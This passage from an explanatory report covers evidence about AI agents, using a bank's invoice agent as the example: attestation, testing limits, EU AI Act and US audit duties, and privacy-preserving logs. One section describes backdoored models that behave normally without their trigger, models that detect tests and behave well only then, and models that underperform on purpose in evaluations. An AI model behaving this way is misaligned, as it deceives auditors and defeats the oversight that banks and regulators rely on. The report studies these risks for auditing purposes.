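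*Attestable Audits* binds results to exact weights but tests a model without its tools. AgentTrust tests the agent with its tools, but the post describes no signature or digest that would tie a score to one version. A statement combining both approaches would need digests of the system prompt, tools and agent software as well as the weights.

### From the test to the next invoice

Suppose the bank has such a statement, and the agent handled all 500 test invoices correctly. If real invoices resemble the test ones, its true error rate is probably below 0.6%, which would still allow up to 60 errors in 10,000 invoices. But some real invoices will be unlike anything in the test. If their share is $u$ and the test's upper limit is $q$, the overall error rate $p$ satisfies only

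$$p \le (1-u)\,q + u$$

With $q = 0.6\%$ and $u = 5\%$, the limit rises to about 5.6%. The bank can't know $u$ in advance, and attackers have an incentive to send invoices that no tester thought of.

Backdoors are the extreme case. Souly and colleagues' poisoned models wrote normally without the trigger, so a test that left out the trigger would have produced a good score and a valid signature.

A model that can detect when it is being tested could cause the same problem. Signs of a test would trigger good behaviour, and the agent might act differently when handling real money. Schnabl and colleagues list models that deliberately underperform in evaluations among the known difficulties of auditing. Their TEE keeps the test questions secret until the test, but the model still has to process them and may detect that they look artificial. For example, a request to book a flight is fairly conspicuous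 to an agent that otherwise receives only invoices.

Testers can make this harder by using old invoices, the live system prompt and a realistic copy of the agent's tools and memory. Gray Swan's recorded sessions provide some of this realism, although the Beam report warns that replaying one on a different model can produce unexpected behaviour. Measuring the model's internal activity might also help, as it did when Vo and colleagues' models stopped mentioning owls. But the researchers built their measurement from other models with the same trait, and a bank that doesn't know what might be wrong with a model has no such examples.

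The bank does not need to predict the model's behavior to enforce the payment limits, because a monitor that covers every route to the bank will block the fifth payment whatever the model does. The bank depends much more on test results for questions that no fixed rule can decide, such as whether the agent will notice that a registered supplier's invoice is fraudulent.

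## What evidence do laws and regulators require?

So far the bank has had to ask the invoice company for every piece of evidence. A law could require the company to provide some of it, including to people with no bargaining power. AI laws contain three kinds of duty: some require a record of origin, some a record of operation, and some a check by an independent party.

| Duty | Kind | Applies from | Must anyone sign it? | What an outsider gets |
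|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 (data governance) | Origin | December 2027 or August 2028 | No | Nothing directly |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 (training summary) | Origin | August 2025 | No | A public summary |
| California AB 2013 (training data) | Origin | January 2026 | No | A public summary |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 (logs) | Operation | December 2027 or August 2028 | No | Nothing directly |
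| EU AI Office investigations | Independent check | 2026 | No | The published decision |

The EU's duties on data governance and logs cover only "high-risk" systems. These are certain safety components of regulated products (Annex I of the Act) and systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or judging whether a person should get credit. Paying suppliers is not on the list, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the invoice agent, and the bank would still have to rely on its contract. But if the company also bought an agent that ranks job applicants, the Act would call the seller the provider and the company the deployer.

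The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. It did so because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. So in December 2026, neither the seller of the ranking agent nor the invoice company has to keep these records yet.

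Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the seller had signed a manifest of the ranking agent in November 2027, an inspector could later compare digests to confirm that the files were still the same. A different digest would show that something had changed, but not whether the change was significant.

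### Records of origin

The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires providers to manage their training, validation and testing data to suit the system's purpose. Their practices must cover how they collected the data, where it came from, and how they labelled and cleaned it. For personal data, they must also cover why the data was originally collected. If the seller of the ranking agent trained it on old job applications, the seller would have to consider why the applicants had submitted them.

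The provider has to document its compliance for the authorities, but not for the public. Article 10 gives neither a job applicant nor the bank a right to see the dataset records. It also doesn't require a digest of the dataset, so an inspector might read an accurate description of a dataset and still be unable to tell whether the provider trained on that version.

The seller may know little about the data if it built the agent on another company's model. The Act therefore requires the two companies to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will provide. The European Union added breaches of this duty to those that can be fined. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from the duty, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The agreement could include a signed manifest and an AIBOM, but the Act requires neither.

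Article 53 covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most agents. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of such a model must publish a summary of its training content, partly to help copyright holders exercise their rights. The duty began on 2 August 2025, according to CADE Project's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. Providers of models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

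The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls its template a "common minimal baseline". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers who collect data online must list the websites that supplied the most. For most providers, these are the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken. A newspaper publisher could check the list for its own site, but the owner of a small blog outside the top 10% couldn't tell from the list whether the blog had been used.

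The accounting firm that suspects a developer of using its invoices would learn even less from the summary. A source of a few hundred documents is far too small for the summary to name, and an outsider cannot test from the summary whether it is complete. The developer could sign it, but the signature would prove only who made the statement, as with the false licence on Books3.

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has similarly required developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary covers the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them or used synthetic data. The voluntary provenance standards cover some of the same subjects, but the law requires a description on a website, not a machine-readable record tied to particular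 files. The bank could read the summary but not link it to the weights digest in a payment's runtime record.

### Records of operation

*Article 12* of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, detect substantial modifications, and monitor the system after release. The article leaves the exact fields open except for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

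Article 12 doesn't mention signatures, linked digests or a transparency log, so an ordinary text file could meet this requirement. If the seller or the invoice company deleted an inconvenient entry from that file, the rest might still look complete. Harmonised standards may eventually add more detail, but they are delayed, which is one reason for the new dates.

Engineers can record more than Article 12 requires. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the article, links logs of a model's answers to identifiers for dataset versions and training runs. An investigator could use those links to trace a bad ranking to the model's training data.

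Whether logs of technical events are enough is disputed. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are "conformance-insufficient" where people and AI work together. It says many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible or from oversight that nobody exercised. If a recruiter approved all 200 of the ranking agent's rejections in a minute, the log might show 200 human approvals. The paper makes a good case for recording more about what the recruiter did, but Article 12 does not clearly require it, and regulators do not have to accept the paper's reading.

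Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. A bank that used a high-risk system to assess borrowers would instead keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

A six-month retention period for logs is short for a recall. If these rules applied to the invoice agent, the company could delete the log of the agent's 3 June payment in early December. If a dataset fault were then discovered in January, the log would be unavailable unless the bank had kept its own copy.

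### Independent checks

The AI Act requires an assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale, but the provider often carries it out. The Omnibus lists the codes that outside assessment bodies must use when they apply for approval. The only Annex III uses on that list involve biometrics, so the seller of the ranking agent would assess its own system. The list also has a code for emerging technologies "including Agentic AI", but this code describes an assessor's expertise and does not require an outside assessment of every agent.

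The AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose AI, can investigate products in more depth after their release. The European Union made it the sole supervisor of many systems built by the same company or group as their underlying general-purpose model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. In these cases, the office may order a company to provide access and explanations and to retain any data the office considers necessary. It may also appoint independent auditors.

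These powers can produce better evidence than a routine log. If the seller of the ranking agent had also developed its model, the office could order the seller to preserve the weights, and could then compare their digests with the logs. A company can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers, and one that refuses to cooperate risks a further penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover per day. The office must publish its decisions on non-compliance, but outsiders would have to trust its account of the evidence.

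In the US, California's AB 1405 deals with a registry of AI auditors, and Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. A registry could help the bank confirm an auditor's identity, but it would not show whether the auditor had compared the running model with the one in the report.

Annual audits can also leave changes unexamined for months. If an auditor examines an agent in January and the company changes the agent's model in February, the next audit could be 11 months away. The auditor could reduce this problem by asking for runtime attestations from the whole year instead of inspecting the system on one day. Readers of the audit report would still rely on the auditor's judgement unless they also received evidence they could check themselves.

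### NIST and the control catalogues

At the US federal level, many requirements for evidence come from security rules for particular sectors and government contractors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes several of the catalogues of controls on which these rules are based. Controls are individual security requirements, such as "keep audit records".

NIST began to address agents directly in early 2026, when it launched an initiative on standards for AI agents and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identifying and authorising software and AI agents. The paper opens a discussion of how organisations should tell agents apart, decide what each may do and keep records of their actions. It binds nobody, and the invoice company cannot yet point to a finished NIST standard for its agent.

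The older catalogues, however, are compulsory for some organisations. MITRE's *Compliance Control Mapping Methodology* (2026), an annex to its attestation framework, identifies the controls in these catalogues that attestation could help prove. It covers two NIST catalogues, US health privacy rules, the payment card industry's standard and a common audit scheme for cloud services, but not the EU AI Act or any other AI law. The annex is still a draft and sets no requirements. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, the page that presents all the documents, invited comments until 31 August 2026.

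For example, control IA-3 in NIST's catalogue SP 800-53 requires an organisation to identify and authenticate chosen devices before they connect to its systems. For the invoice company's server, the evidence would be the processor's signed report, tied to the server's connection with the bank. MITRE rates this evidence "Full", which it defines as directly and completely satisfying the technical requirements of the control as written.

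For the same control, MITRE rates the agent's SPIRE credential as "Partial" because it complements hardware attestation but does not replace it. MITRE does not define "Partial" or the weaker term "supportive", used elsewhere. Its examples suggest that partial evidence helps meet a control but needs other evidence too.

A full rating therefore means less than it seems to. Even with attestation, someone at the bank must decide which devices IA-3 applies to. A report forged with a stolen chip key would also look like full evidence. For a control about keeping logs, the evidence might show that nobody had altered the logs, but not that they contained the right events.

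MITRE says that attestation gives relevant evidence for about 21 of the 110 controls that many US defence contractors must meet, although the main table in its mapping lists only 13. Controls outside the mapping include staff training, physical security and decisions that need human judgement. MITRE also warns that assessors may interpret a control differently, and that the mapping does not replace a formal audit.

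The annex proposes that a verifier issue a signed statement for each control. The statement contains the control's identifier, references to the evidence, the coverage level, the machine and the time. It also records how much the verifier had to trust the cloud provider, because some controls require evidence independent of that provider. MITRE recommends that a statement expire after one reporting interval. At the default interval of 60 seconds, an auditor could receive up to 525,600 statements a year for one control on one machine, and could search them for gaps. An AI law could use the same format, but someone would first have to map the law's duties to the evidence.

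### Keeping logs without exposing people or secrets

A more detailed log is more useful to an investigator but can do more harm if someone misuses it. The ranking agent's log might contain job applicants' work histories and health problems. The invoice agent's log would reveal what the company pays its suppliers, and its prompts might include confidential contracts.

EU data protection law requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, and for no longer than they need it. Article 26 of the AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, unless data protection law provides otherwise. But the Act does not specify which entries the invoice company should delete early. An applicant who asks for deletion might later need the same entry to show that the agent treated her unfairly.

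Trade secrets create a similar tension. A company under investigation may see the AI Office's file, but only on terms that protect other companies' business secrets. The office can still disclose what it needs to prove an infringement. These rules protect secrets within an investigation, but they do not help the bank, which wants evidence before every payment.

The invoice company can partly solve this by keeping the full entries and publishing only their digests in a transparency log, so it can't change an entry later without detection. A plain digest may still reveal the entry, because an outsider can hash guesses and compare the results with the digest. If the payment's format and date are known, 1,000 possible suppliers and amounts of up to €5,000, counted in cents, give 500 million combinations, which a modern graphics card can try in about a second.

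The company can prevent this by adding a long random number $r$ to each entry $e$ before hashing it:

$$c = H(r \,\|\, e)$$

The company publishes $c$ and keeps $r$ secret. To prove one payment to the bank, it reveals that entry, its $r$ and the path through the Merkle tree, and keeps the other entries private. If it must later delete an applicant's data, it can erase both $e$ and $r$. The public log stays intact, and nobody can feasibly recover the entry from its digest. But nobody can investigate the deleted entry. And until the company reveals an entry, nobody can tell from its digest whether the agent followed the policy.

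Another partial answer is to send out only signed verdicts. A verifier inside a TEE could read the complete log, apply the payment rules and sign "pass" without exporting any invoices. MITRE's statements about controls similarly refer to the evidence without including it. The bank would still have to trust the software and reference values behind the verdict.

A verdict also records only the result of the check made at the time. If the publisher of a dataset announces a fault in November, the bank cannot tell from a June "pass" which model ran. The company could send the bank a verdict with the model's digest for each payment, publish digests of the full entries, and keep the entries for a regulator with the power to demand them. The bank would then not see most customer data and prices, but if the company had already deleted the June entries, the regulator would have only digests to examine.
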